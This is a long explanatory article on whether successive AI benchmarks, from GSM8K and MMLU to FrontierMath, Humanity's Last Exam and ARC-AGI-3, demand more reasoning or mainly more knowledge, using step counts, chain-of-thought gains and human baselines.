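Six steps are well within GSM8K's range of two to eight. The knowledge required has grown far more than the number of steps, from multiplication to p-adic analysis, and so has the difficulty of finding an approach. The order of the calculations follows almost directly from Mrs. Lim's story, whereas the FrontierMath problem does not mention roots or logarithms. Epoch took the idea from the Skolem–Mahler–Lech theorem, which is about such sequences, and a solver who does not think of something similar may never get started.

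A model can also earn full marks with less work than Epoch's solution involves, because Epoch lets models run Python code and grades only the final answer. A model that has reached step 2 could write a short program to test primes one at a time until the polynomial matches (x − 1)⁴. The program would have to test only about 200 primes before it reached 9,811, so the model wouldn't need the factorisations in steps 3 and 4. The model could also skip the proof in step 6 and trust that the condition in step 2 is necessary. With these shortcuts, the problem mostly requires knowledge and the choice of approach.

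### Why the step counts are hard to compare

One of Epoch's harder sample problems concerns the remainders when powers of 2 and 3 are divided by a prime. These remainders eventually repeat, and the task is to find the share of primes for which the cycle is longer for 2 than for 3, to seven decimal places. Epoch outlines the solution in four steps, the same number as in the problem about Mrs. Lim's milk. But the first step takes two lemmas and a formula with several special cases, and the final calculation needs a computer program.

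Even for a single test, the number of steps depends on who counts them. *TinyGSM* gives a range of two to 11 steps for GSM8K, while Cobbe and colleagues give two to eight. The second step in the Mrs. Lim problem adds three numbers, so one person might count it as one step and another as two. Both ranges come from researchers who built the test or trained models for it, and neither paper reports how often independent raters would agree.

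The written solutions can also be wrong. In one of the three example problems that Cobbe and colleagues print, Tina serves 36 sodas at a party. Three guests drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five, for a total of 22, which leaves 14. The printed solution adds an extra 3 to the total and concludes that 11 are left. The researchers estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, so this example may be unrepresentative. But anyone who counted steps from that solution would include an unnecessary addition.

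### Changing the steps while keeping the mathematics

Errors compound over a chain of steps, so longer problems should be harder even if each step is easy. To test this, researchers have to vary the number of steps while keeping the required mathematics the same. Saxton and colleagues came close in 2019. Their best model scored 90% or more on adding and subtracting several numbers, and on multiplying and dividing them. When a question mixed all four operations and used parentheses, the score fell to about 50%. The answers were of similar size in all three sets, so larger numbers do not explain the drop.

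The researchers suspected that the model could handle a plain sum all at once, while parentheses forced it to work out intermediate values. To calculate (7 − 3) × (2 + 6), for example, a solver needs the 4 and the 8 before it can multiply. If that explanation is right, the model struggled because some steps depended on others. Mixing the operations may also have contributed.

In a simpler variation, the researchers asked models to add a string of 1s. The models were right for up to six 1s but answered 6 when given seven. The same models could correctly add seven varied numbers, some in the hundreds, so the number of additions was not the problem. The researchers had no good explanation for the failure. For newer models, the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues is a cleaner test, because accuracy fell even though every turn required the same kind of addition.

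Two other early experiments varied how much working the models wrote out. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to answer GSM8K problems without intermediate steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. But Hendrycks and colleagues found that their models did worse on MATH when they wrote out a solution before answering. If the benefit of written steps measured reasoning demand, MATH would demand less reasoning than GSM8K, which is hard to believe. The models probably made so many mistakes in their MATH solutions that the extra text made their answers worse. Comparing scores with and without written steps is informative only for a model that can carry out at least some of the steps.

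### Separating reasoning from knowledge

The move from GSM8K to MATH is the best evidence in this family for rising reasoning demand. MATH requires more knowledge, but most of it is still within reach of a good high-school student. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, most of the problems cannot be solved by applying school methods directly, so the solver has to find an approach. The marble problem shows how this can raise reasoning demand even when the solution is short. None of these studies measured the increase, though, and an experienced competitor may recognise a standard trick that a beginner has to invent.

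FrontierMath requires so much more knowledge than MATH that lower scores alone are weak evidence that it demands more reasoning. It is also unclear which facts a rater should assume a FrontierMath solver already knows. If the solver of the sequence problem already knows that every root must leave remainder 1, the rest of the solution is about as long as the one for the milk problem, apart from the larger numbers. A solver who knows only the basics of p-adic analysis has to discover and justify that condition, which is most of the work. Boratko and colleagues' raters faced the same difficulty with the question about redwoods.

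One way to separate the two is to give a model access to the facts and see whether its score improves. Epoch came close to doing this when it tested GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4. In one run the model could search the web, including published mathematics papers. In another it used Epoch's usual setup, which has Python but no search. It solved six of the 48 problems each time, though not all the same ones. If missing facts had been the main obstacle, search should have raised the score. But a sample this small could easily hide a modest benefit, and search helps little when the model doesn't know which theorem to look for.

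## General exams, from MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

General exams test models on many subjects. Since 2020, researchers have released new ones to replace those that models had mastered. They made the newer exams harder by requiring more inference and asking about rarer facts.

### Four exams

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, which has 57 tasks in the humanities, social sciences, sciences and other fields. Students collected the questions from free websites, and some are practice questions for a professional psychology exam.

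GPQA (2023) has 448 questions that experts wrote in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), highly skilled people from outside the field answered only 34% correctly even with ample resources, compared with 25% for guessing. This suggests that GPQA requires expertise, but experts both know more facts and have more practice reasoning with them, so the result doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from reasoning.

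Wang, Ma and colleagues considered MMLU mostly a test of knowledge, so they revised it in *MMLU-Pro* (2024). They removed easy questions, added science and engineering problems, and increased the answer options from four to as many as ten.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains questions in more than 100 subjects from nearly 1,000 experts, and includes only those that leading models had failed.

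The table's latest score for Humanity's Last Exam comes from *Watson & Holmes* (2026), and the verdict on GPQA comes from Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026).

| Exam | Questions | Answer format | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | About 14,000 | 4 options | 86.4% (GPT-4, March 2023); over 90% by 2025 |
| GPQA | 448 | 4 options | Saturated by May 2026 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | Up to 10 options | 72.6% (GPT-4o, 2024) |
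| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 76% short answer, 24% multiple choice | 13.4% (o3-mini, text questions only, early 2025); about 38% (February 2026) |

Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The 38% figure suggests progress was somewhat slower, but it predates the strongest models of 2026.

### How MMLU-Pro became harder

To find the easy questions in MMLU, Wang and colleagues gave 13,937 of them to eight small models and dropped every question that more than four of the models answered correctly. This removed 42% of the questions overall, but 57% of those in history, 55% in psychology and only 16% in mathematics. Mathematics, physics, chemistry, computer science and engineering together rose from 18% to 24% of the questions before the researchers added any new ones. The small models were evidently better at recalling history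 than at doing mathematics, so the filter removed fewer questions from subjects that involve calculation.

The new problems pushed the exam further in that direction. About 93% of the engineering questions come from a website of worked science and engineering problems, and many require the solver to derive a formula and then calculate with it in several steps. But the subjects that seem to require the most calculation were not consistently the hardest for GPT-4o. It scored 55.0% in engineering, well below its average, but 51.0% in law, where all the questions came from MMLU, and 76.1% in mathematics, above its average.

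The extra answer options made the exam harder without necessarily requiring more reasoning. Suppose a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. GPT-4o's 88.7% on MMLU would then mean that it knew about 85% of the answers and guessed the rest. The same knowledge would give 86.5% with MMLU-Pro's average of 9.5 options. Fewer lucky guesses would explain about 2 of the 16 points that GPT-4o lost between the exams. For Gemma-7B, a much weaker model, they would explain about 7 of 29 points. The true effect may be larger, because models can often rule out some options, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote the extra ones to be plausible.

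Wang and colleagues also asked experts to find the causes of 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on MMLU-Pro. The experts attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation errors. MMLU-Pro therefore tests both knowledge and reasoning, but without a similar analysis of mistakes on MMLU, we can't tell whether the balance between them changed.

### The gain from a chain of thought

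A more direct comparison uses the gain from a chain of thought, the difference between a model's scores with and without written steps. If a question requires dependent steps, writing them out should help, because the model can use each result in the next step. The gain also avoids one problem with human labels. A rater may see many steps in a question that a model can answer with a shortcut, but a model that takes the shortcut should gain little from writing out steps.

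Wang and colleagues measured the gain on both exams:

| Model | MMLU, immediate answer | MMLU, chain of thought | Gain in points | MMLU-Pro, immediate answer | MMLU-Pro, chain of thought | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.7% | 1.5 | 53.5% | 72.6% | 19.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7% | 86.5% | −0.2 | 48.4% | 63.7% | 15.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0% | 79.4% | 1.4 | 47.5% | 55.7% | 8.2 |
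| Llama-3-8B | 66.6% | 62.7% | −3.9 | 31.5% | 35.4% | 3.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0% | 62.4% | −3.6 | 27.0% | 33.7% | 6.7 |

All five models gained more on MMLU-Pro. Part of the difference for GPT-4o could come from MMLU's ceiling, since a model that already scores 87.2% cannot gain 19 points. But the difference remains when the gains are measured in odds, which allow for the ceiling. A chain of thought multiplied GPT-4o's odds of a correct answer by about 1.15 on MMLU and 2.3 on MMLU-Pro. The two weakest models had plenty of room to improve on MMLU, yet their scores fell. These results are good evidence that MMLU-Pro contains more questions where written steps help.

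### What the gain measures

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, studied which kinds of questions models answer better with a chain of thought. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with an immediate answer, with 1,218 comparisons in all. A chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

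Sprague and colleagues then ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found the same pattern. The gain reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, the school word problems, but was close to zero on most tests of common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. These cases also produced most of the gain on MMLU-Pro.

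The larger gain on MMLU-Pro therefore probably reflects a larger share of calculation. Calculation counts as reasoning demand because a solver who knows the formula still has to work through the steps, but most of it is execution rather than planning.

Another of their experiments supports this interpretation. The researchers had models write a plan for solving school word problems as a Python program, then compared answering immediately, working through the program step by step, and handing it to a Python interpreter. For many models and tests, the plan alone accounted for little of the gain, and working through it helped much more. The interpreter usually did best. A chain of thought seems to help mainly by letting a model keep track of intermediate results.

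The gain can therefore be small or absent on questions that require reasoning but little calculation. MuSiQue, the reading test with two to four hops per question, showed no overall gain. Each hop is a simple lookup, and a model may be able to do a few without writing anything down. A question that requires one clever idea and no calculation might also show a small gain.

The models in these experiments came before the first reasoning models. If researchers repeated the MMLU and MMLU-Pro comparison with current models, some of the gain on both exams would probably come from better recall, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

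### Why Humanity's Last Exam is hard

Before anyone could submit a question to Humanity's Last Exam, an automatic check tested it on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if no more than one got it right. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed the check and went to expert reviewers, and 2,500 are in the public exam.

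These models therefore scored low partly because of how Phan and colleagues selected the questions. At release, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. The scores are above zero because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. The check removes the 100 or so it answers correctly, but it still has a 10% chance on each of the rest, so it will score about 10% on the finished exam. Models outside the check did not do much better at first. Grok 2 scored 3.0%, which suggests that models of that generation tended to fail the same questions.

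A contributor could defeat the models with a difficult argument or with an obscure fact, and the exam has both. One sample question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in a hummingbird. It requires one step for anyone who knows the anatomy. Another places two markers at the ends of one edge of a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. At each step, someone picks one of the markers at random and moves it to a random neighbour of the other. The task is to decide for which of five classes of graph this process always settles into a state where every placement is equally likely. The solution is short:

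1. A move is equally likely to put the chosen marker on any neighbour of the other marker. If all placements were equally likely before the move, they still are afterwards, whatever the graph.
2. So the answer depends only on whether the markers can get from any placement to any other.
3. They cannot if the graph is in separate pieces. They also cannot if it is bipartite, meaning that its points form two groups and every line runs between the groups, because each marker then stays in its own group forever.
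4. In any other graph, a loop with an odd number of points lets the markers change places. The answer is the class of connected graphs that are not bipartite.

A student who has taken an introductory course in probability and graph theory knows the material needed for this question, but still has to work out the argument. Both questions passed the same check, so a rater cannot use that check to tell whether a question mainly requires knowledge or reasoning.

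In their instructions to contributors, Phan and colleagues asked for mathematics problems that test deep reasoning, but also accepted questions about precise historical details, trivia and local customs. Some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, to test knowledge that is hard to find on the internet. The organisers also looked for questions that models could answer only with a search tool, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. This filtering makes the remaining facts rarer, but does not make the questions require more inference.

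The mix of subjects is stronger evidence of higher reasoning demand. Mathematics makes up about 8% of the MMLU questions that Wang and colleagues started with, 11% of MMLU-Pro, and 41% of Humanity's Last Exam. If mathematics questions usually require more reasoning than others, the average demand has risen, even if the other questions are mostly about obscure facts.

Early scores by subject roughly fit the idea that the exam combines two kinds of questions. On text questions, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 18.6% in mathematics and 5.2% in the humanities, while GPT-4o scored between 2% and 3% in both. But DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, did slightly better in the humanities (10.4%) than in mathematics (9.1%). The models were trained differently, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

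Models may fail some questions because the official answer is wrong. A filter that keeps only the questions models fail therefore tends to keep these errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models solve 800 of the other 950. The filter then leaves 200 questions, and the share with errors rises from 5% to 25%. Expert review should remove some of these errors, but the organisers did not expect reviewers to check a full solution if this would take more than five minutes. After later corrections, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of public questions, and on about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. Disagreement does not prove an error, since some answers depend on research that other experts had not seen, but it makes a low score harder to interpret as a failure of either knowledge or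 reasoning.

### Whether the exam measures one ability

In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson concluded that Humanity's Last Exam measures a single ability, which they call general reasoning. They analysed the answers of 29 models to 428 multiple-choice questions, after removing 85 that no model got right. Models that did well in one large subject area usually did well overall, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.87. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the main variation in how models answered the questions.

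The paper also reports an omega of 0.998, a statistic meant to show how much of the variation comes from one common factor. This is weaker evidence for a common factor than it looks, because the formula assumes a single factor and gives a result near 1 whenever there are many questions. If all 428 questions had a weak loading of 0.3 on the common factor, where 1 is the maximum, the formula would still give about 0.98.

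The correlations are better evidence for a general factor, but they don't show that this factor is reasoning. A model that has learned more facts in every subject would also do better across the exam. One example from Sharma and colleagues asks for the standard pitch accent of the Japanese word for "younger brother", which a solver has to know already. Success on questions like this could correlate with success on the graph problem because stronger models tend to do better on both.

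### Sorting medical questions by type

In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate questions that test knowledge from questions that test reasoning in 11 medical and biological tests, including parts of MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Experts had already labeled the questions in one recent medical exam, MedXpertQA, as knowledge or reasoning. The researchers used these labels to train a small language model as a classifier, which they then applied to the other tests.

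One question in the knowledge group asks which element causes a type of poisoning in livestock. A question in the reasoning group describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor. He is sweating and wheezing, and his pupils are small. To choose a treatment, the solver is meant to recognise the symptoms of pesticide poisoning, connect them with the farm equipment, and then identify the drug that counters the poison.

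On 100 test questions, half from each group, the classifier matched the original labels 81% of the time, and a medical expert matched them 79%. Chance agreement is 50% because the groups were the same size, so Cohen's kappa is 0.62 for the classifier and 0.58 for the expert. Agreement on reasoning labels for school science questions was much lower, with a kappa of probably about 0.18. But Thapa and colleagues' raters had an easier task because they chose between only two broad categories.

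The classifier may also be responding to style. A formula based only on a question's word count matched the labels 72% of the time, because questions labeled as reasoning tend to be longer. Long descriptions of patients often require combining several findings, but a doctor, or a model that has seen many exam questions, might recognise the mechanic's poisoning immediately.

Across all 11 tests, the classifier put 32.8% of questions in the reasoning group. To check its results outside MedXpertQA, Thapa and colleagues had an expert label 50 questions from each group without seeing the classifier's choice. The expert agreed with the classifier on 85 of the 100. If the 15 disagreements were evenly divided between the groups, the expert's labels would imply a reasoning share of about 38%. If all 15 were in one group, the share would be about 23% or 53%, depending on the group. Most of the questions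 probably require recall more than reasoning.

In MedXpertQA itself, the expert labels put about 76% of questions in the reasoning group. This suggests that at least one newer medical exam requires considerably more reasoning than the collection as a whole, although different raters produced the two figures. Sorting questions into two groups also hides those that require a lot of both knowledge and reasoning. The ADeLe study avoids this problem by rating exam questions for each on a separate scale.

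The models scored lower on the reasoning group:

| Model | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 58.5% | 14.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 68.2% | 53.6% | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.7% | 58.9% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% | 11.0 |
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 68.9% | 8.1 |

If the harder tests in the collection have more questions in the reasoning group, as MedXpertQA may, part of the gap comes from features of those tests other than reasoning, such as rarer diseases.

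The comparison between models gives some support to the labels. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 4.0 points higher than GPT-4o on knowledge questions and 10.4 points higher on reasoning questions. But QwQ-32B, also a reasoning model, had as large a gap between its knowledge and reasoning scores as GPT-4o did.

When Thapa and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason step by step, its score rose by 8.5 points on questions labeled as knowledge (from 48.4% to 56.9%) but by only 4.7 points on questions labeled as reasoning (from 36.0% to 40.7%). If the gain from a chain of thought measured reasoning demand, the knowledge questions would require more reasoning, which contradicts the labels. More likely, writing out the steps helped the model recall medical facts, and the model was too weak to work through many of the harder cases.

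## Puzzle tests that need little knowledge: BIG-Bench Hard and ARC

A new medical exam may be harder than an old one because it covers rarer diseases. A harder version of a puzzle test is more likely to demand more reasoning, because solvers follow rules or find patterns using little more than common knowledge. Two families of these tests have gone through several versions: BIG-Bench Hard, a set of mostly short written puzzles, and ARC-AGI, which began as puzzles on coloured grids and now includes small games.

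### Replacing the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench Hard (2022) is a subset of BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks by 450 authors, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that its creators dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater. They also dropped tasks with too few examples or no simple scoring rule, which left 23 tasks.

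By early 2025 the top models scored over 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and developers had stopped reporting it. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) replaced each of its 23 tasks with a harder one in a similar domain. They criticized the old questions for being short, at an average of 700 characters, and for mostly needing few steps of reasoning. Guessing also earned a high score, because eight tasks had two possible answers and another five had at most five. Some questions had shortcuts too. In one task, models had to name the shape that a list of drawing commands produces, and the answer was "triangle" whenever the list had three line commands.

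Some replacement tasks require inference where the old ones required knowledge. The old adjective-order task required only the normal English order, which fluent speakers know. The new one gives examples from an altered version of English, and the solver must work out the order from them and apply it. But the new sports task depends on a lot of sports knowledge, so the amount of knowledge required still varies somewhat, even in this family of tests.

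Kazemi and colleagues call their method semi-adversarial. They tested each draft task on two Gemini models, one of them a reasoning model, and kept making it harder until both scored below 70%. Like the filter for Humanity's Last Exam, this method guarantees that the tasks are difficult, but not that they demand reasoning.

The task on Boolean expressions, which are statements built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", shows how this worked. The old example below comes from their paper, and the new one is invented in the style they describe.

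| | Old task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | (not True) or False | not (the capital of Canada is Ottawa) or (7 × 8 is less than 50) |
| Step 1 | "Not True" is false. | Ottawa is the capital, so the first statement is true. |
| Step 2 | "False or False" is false. | "Not true" is false. |
| Step 3 | | 7 × 8 is 56, so the second statement is false. |
| Step 4 | | "False or false" is false. |

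The researchers first tried making the expressions longer. This had little effect on their reference model, which wrote a line of Python to evaluate the whole expression at once. They then replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with sentences, which Python cannot evaluate. On the finished task, GPT-4o scored 22.5%, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing, while the reasoning model o3-mini scored 67.0%.

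A person working by hand would find the longer expressions more work, but the sentence about Ottawa would add very little. The extra terms made the problem no harder for the model, but the sentences stopped it from using its shortcut. The same change to a test can therefore add a lot of reasoning for one kind of solver and very little for another.

Kazemi and colleagues estimated how much more thinking the new set requires by comparing the length of one model's answers on the two sets. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote about seven times as much per task on the new set. The questions were also about six times as long, and having more text to work through may itself make a model write more. But its answers grew longer on all 23 tasks, including the two whose questions did not, so longer questions can't be the whole explanation. This is fairly good evidence that the new tasks take more steps, though answer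 length does not measure how many of those steps are routine, such as checking each item in a long list.

In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 23.9% of the new questions correctly, the best result for a model without special training in reasoning. The best reasoning model, o3-mini, answered 54.2%. The official scores are lower, at 9.8% and 44.8%, because they use a harmonic mean, which falls sharply when a model does badly on some tasks. A model with 90% on one task and 2% on another has an ordinary average of 46% but a harmonic mean of about 4%.

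The advantage of o3-mini over GPT-4o varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a long list | 6.5% | 90.0% | 83.5 |
| Finding a meeting time that fits several calendars | 0.0% | 68.5% | 68.5 |
| Arithmetic with newly defined operations | 5.5% | 73.0% | 67.5 |
| Sports questions | 25.0% | 26.5% | 1.5 |
| Judging causes | 54.0% | 54.0% | 0.0 |
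| Choosing the funniest cartoon caption | 23.0% | 16.0% | −7.0 |
| Recognising sarcasm | 38.5% | 24.0% | −14.5 |

The large gains are on tasks with many exact steps. Replacing the last three tasks with more counting and scheduling would make o3-mini look far more advanced than GPT-4o without either model changing. BIG-Bench Extra Hard covers roughly the same domains as its predecessor, so it is more demanding mostly because the tasks themselves changed. MMLU-Pro, in contrast, is harder than MMLU partly because more of its questions are about mathematics and engineering.

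### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language and only basic knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea that objects persist. The 2026 survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* finds that most of them need only one or two reasoning steps. A typical rule might be that objects fall to the bottom of the grid.

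*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) kept the format but combined several rules in one puzzle. In one example, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects, and fits each one into the hole that matches its shape. In another, the solver places objects one after another, and the position of each depends on the one before. Other puzzles have rules that change with context. In an invented example, shapes move left if they have a red border and right if they do not.

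ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 turn-based games, which the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has at most seven kinds of action. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. In the game cd82, for example, the player turns a container and pours paint from it to reproduce a picture in the corner. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

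The score for each level is the ratio of the human's number of actions to the model's, squared, with a cap for unusually efficient play. If a good human player finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 20, the model gets 25%. A model could therefore finish every game and still score low, so percentages on ARC-AGI-3 are not directly comparable to those on the first two versions.

The recent scores for the first two versions come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and those for the third come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

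| Version | Early best score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 20% (competition winner, 2020) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 3.0% (o3 and o3-mini, May 2025) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% with the Standard harness, 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness (both GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

A harness is the software that passes a model its inputs and carries out its actions. The Standard harness lets the model choose which notes to keep from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses older parts of a long session.

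### Human results as a fixed reference

Models improve every few months, but people's ability to solve puzzles barely changes over a few years. Human results can therefore help show whether a test became harder for everyone or mainly for models. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, emphasises that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. This means that at least two people solved each task, usually out of about ten who tried, not that a typical person solves them all.

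A task can pass this check by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least two of nine random testers solve it is about 26%. *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a LessWrong post, makes the same criticism and notes that the 98% human score listed for ARC-AGI-1 came from one person who attempted 100 tasks. The human scores for the two versions measure different things, so the slightly higher score for the second version doesn't show that it is easier for people.

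Average results are more useful. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) reports them for ARC-AGI-1, based on tests of 1,729 online workers. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, and players solved every level in 145 of those plays.

| Version | Average human success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation puzzles | 60.2% within two attempts | Mean of 6 min 39 s per attempt |
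| ARC-AGI-2 | 66% of attempted test grids | Median of 2.2 min for a solved grid |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | 42% of plays solved the whole game | Median of 8.1 min for a solved game |

The times for the second and third versions include candidate tasks that did not make it into the final tests. The 66% for ARC-AGI-2 may also be too high for the puzzles on which ARC Prize tests models. The LessWrong post estimates from a chart in the ARC-AGI-2 paper that people solved at most 53% of those puzzles.

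Even if the lower human figure of 53% is correct, people did only slightly worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, while models did far worse. The reasoning model o3 scored 53.0% on the first version and 3.0% on the second, so its odds of success fell by a factor of about 36. The human odds fell by a factor of about 1.3 if the true figure is 53%, and rose slightly if it is 66%. The two human studies recruited different people and paid them differently, but this could hardly hide a drop nearly as large as o3's, so most of the added difficulty was specific to models.

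The second version may still require more reasoning from people than the first, because a puzzle can take more steps without lowering accuracy. More steps should take more time, but the evidence on time conflicts. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives an average of about 30 seconds for a puzzle in the first version and 300 seconds for one in the second, but cites no source for either figure. Chollet and colleagues report 2.7 minutes, or about 160 seconds, for the second.

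The workers in LeGris and colleagues' study took more than twice as long as this on ARC-AGI-1. Some of the difference may come from the study's drawing tools, or from participants having to describe their solutions in words. Chollet and colleagues are probably right that people can solve many of the older puzzles almost instantly but need deliberate thought for the newer ones, since the newer examples plainly involve more steps. Still, nobody seems to have timed the same people on both versions with the same tools, so it is uncertain how much more reasoning the newer puzzles require of people.

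ARC-AGI-3 is harder to compare, because solving a game means solving at least six levels in a row. An independent 87% chance of passing each of six levels would be enough for a 42% chance of solving the game. The median time for a solved game was 8.1 minutes, or less than 1.4 minutes per level, compared with 2.2 minutes for a single ARC-AGI-2 grid. By both measures, one level is no more demanding for people than one of the earlier puzzles, although the private games are harder than the public ones. Even so, the best models initially scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

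The demand on the models' weak points therefore grew most from version to version. Chollet and his colleagues intended this, since their guideline for tasks is "easy for humans, hard for AI". This focus makes the series useful for finding out what models cannot yet do, but a poor measure of how much reasoning a task requires of solvers in general.

### Which weak points the new versions exposed

The models struggled with ARC-AGI-2 partly because a shortcut that worked on ARC-AGI-1 no longer did. In the 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1, the leading programs tried huge numbers of combinations of simple grid operations until one fitted the examples. Together, the entries solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly in this way. Chollet and colleagues designed the second version to resist such searches. This forces a program to reason more but makes little difference to a person, who could never have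 tried thousands of combinations.

In ARC-AGI-3, models often failed to connect what they had observed. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In cd82, the paint game, Opus 4.7 worked out by its sixth step that one action turned the container and another poured the paint, but it never realised that it had to line up the container before pouring. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. These are failures of reasoning, though 8 of 11 people solved cd82.

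Memory explains another large part of the low scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the original official harness, which discarded a model's reasoning after every action. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed older material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model had got past the first level of cd82 on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

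GPT-6 Astra shows the same effect in ARC Prize's own tests. At the same "high" reasoning setting, it scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The games require the same inferences with either harness, so their reasoning demand cannot explain the 45-point gap. A model without its earlier reasoning may have to rebuild a theory of the game that a person playing for eight minutes would remember from the first minute.

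Perception may also matter, because a person sees a picture while a model usually receives 4,096 numbers. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that perception is not the limit. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game, so it could evidently interpret that game's grids. But it stayed at 0% on another game with the same harness, and one success is weak evidence about the other games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning.

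High scores on the older versions may also overstate how much reasoning models do, because developers can make an unfamiliar kind of puzzle familiar through training. They can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically, and train it on the correct ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's standard colour names for the numbers in a grid, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours.

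Training on similar games may have helped with ARC-AGI-3 too. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times the previous record. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This pattern is consistent with training on similar games but does not prove that it happened. If that explanation is right, knowledge of a test's format can raise later models' scores, even if the test required almost no knowledge when it came out.

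## Surveys of which benchmarks developers use

Average reasoning demand can also rise because developers change which tests they use. To measure this, researchers need a dated list of the tests developers use and a rating of how much reasoning each requires. Three recent surveys offer lists, but they group the tests by topic or format and do not rate their reasoning demand.

### New tests since 2023

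In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their models by August 2025, and sorted the 52 benchmarks used into seven types of reasoning. They found that after 2023 the developers adopted more tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and multimodal reasoning, which involves images or video. The developers also adopted more tests of skills specific to language models, such as using tools and following instructions. Deveci and Ataman report no newly adopted tests of reading comprehension or common sense, although other researchers had published several.

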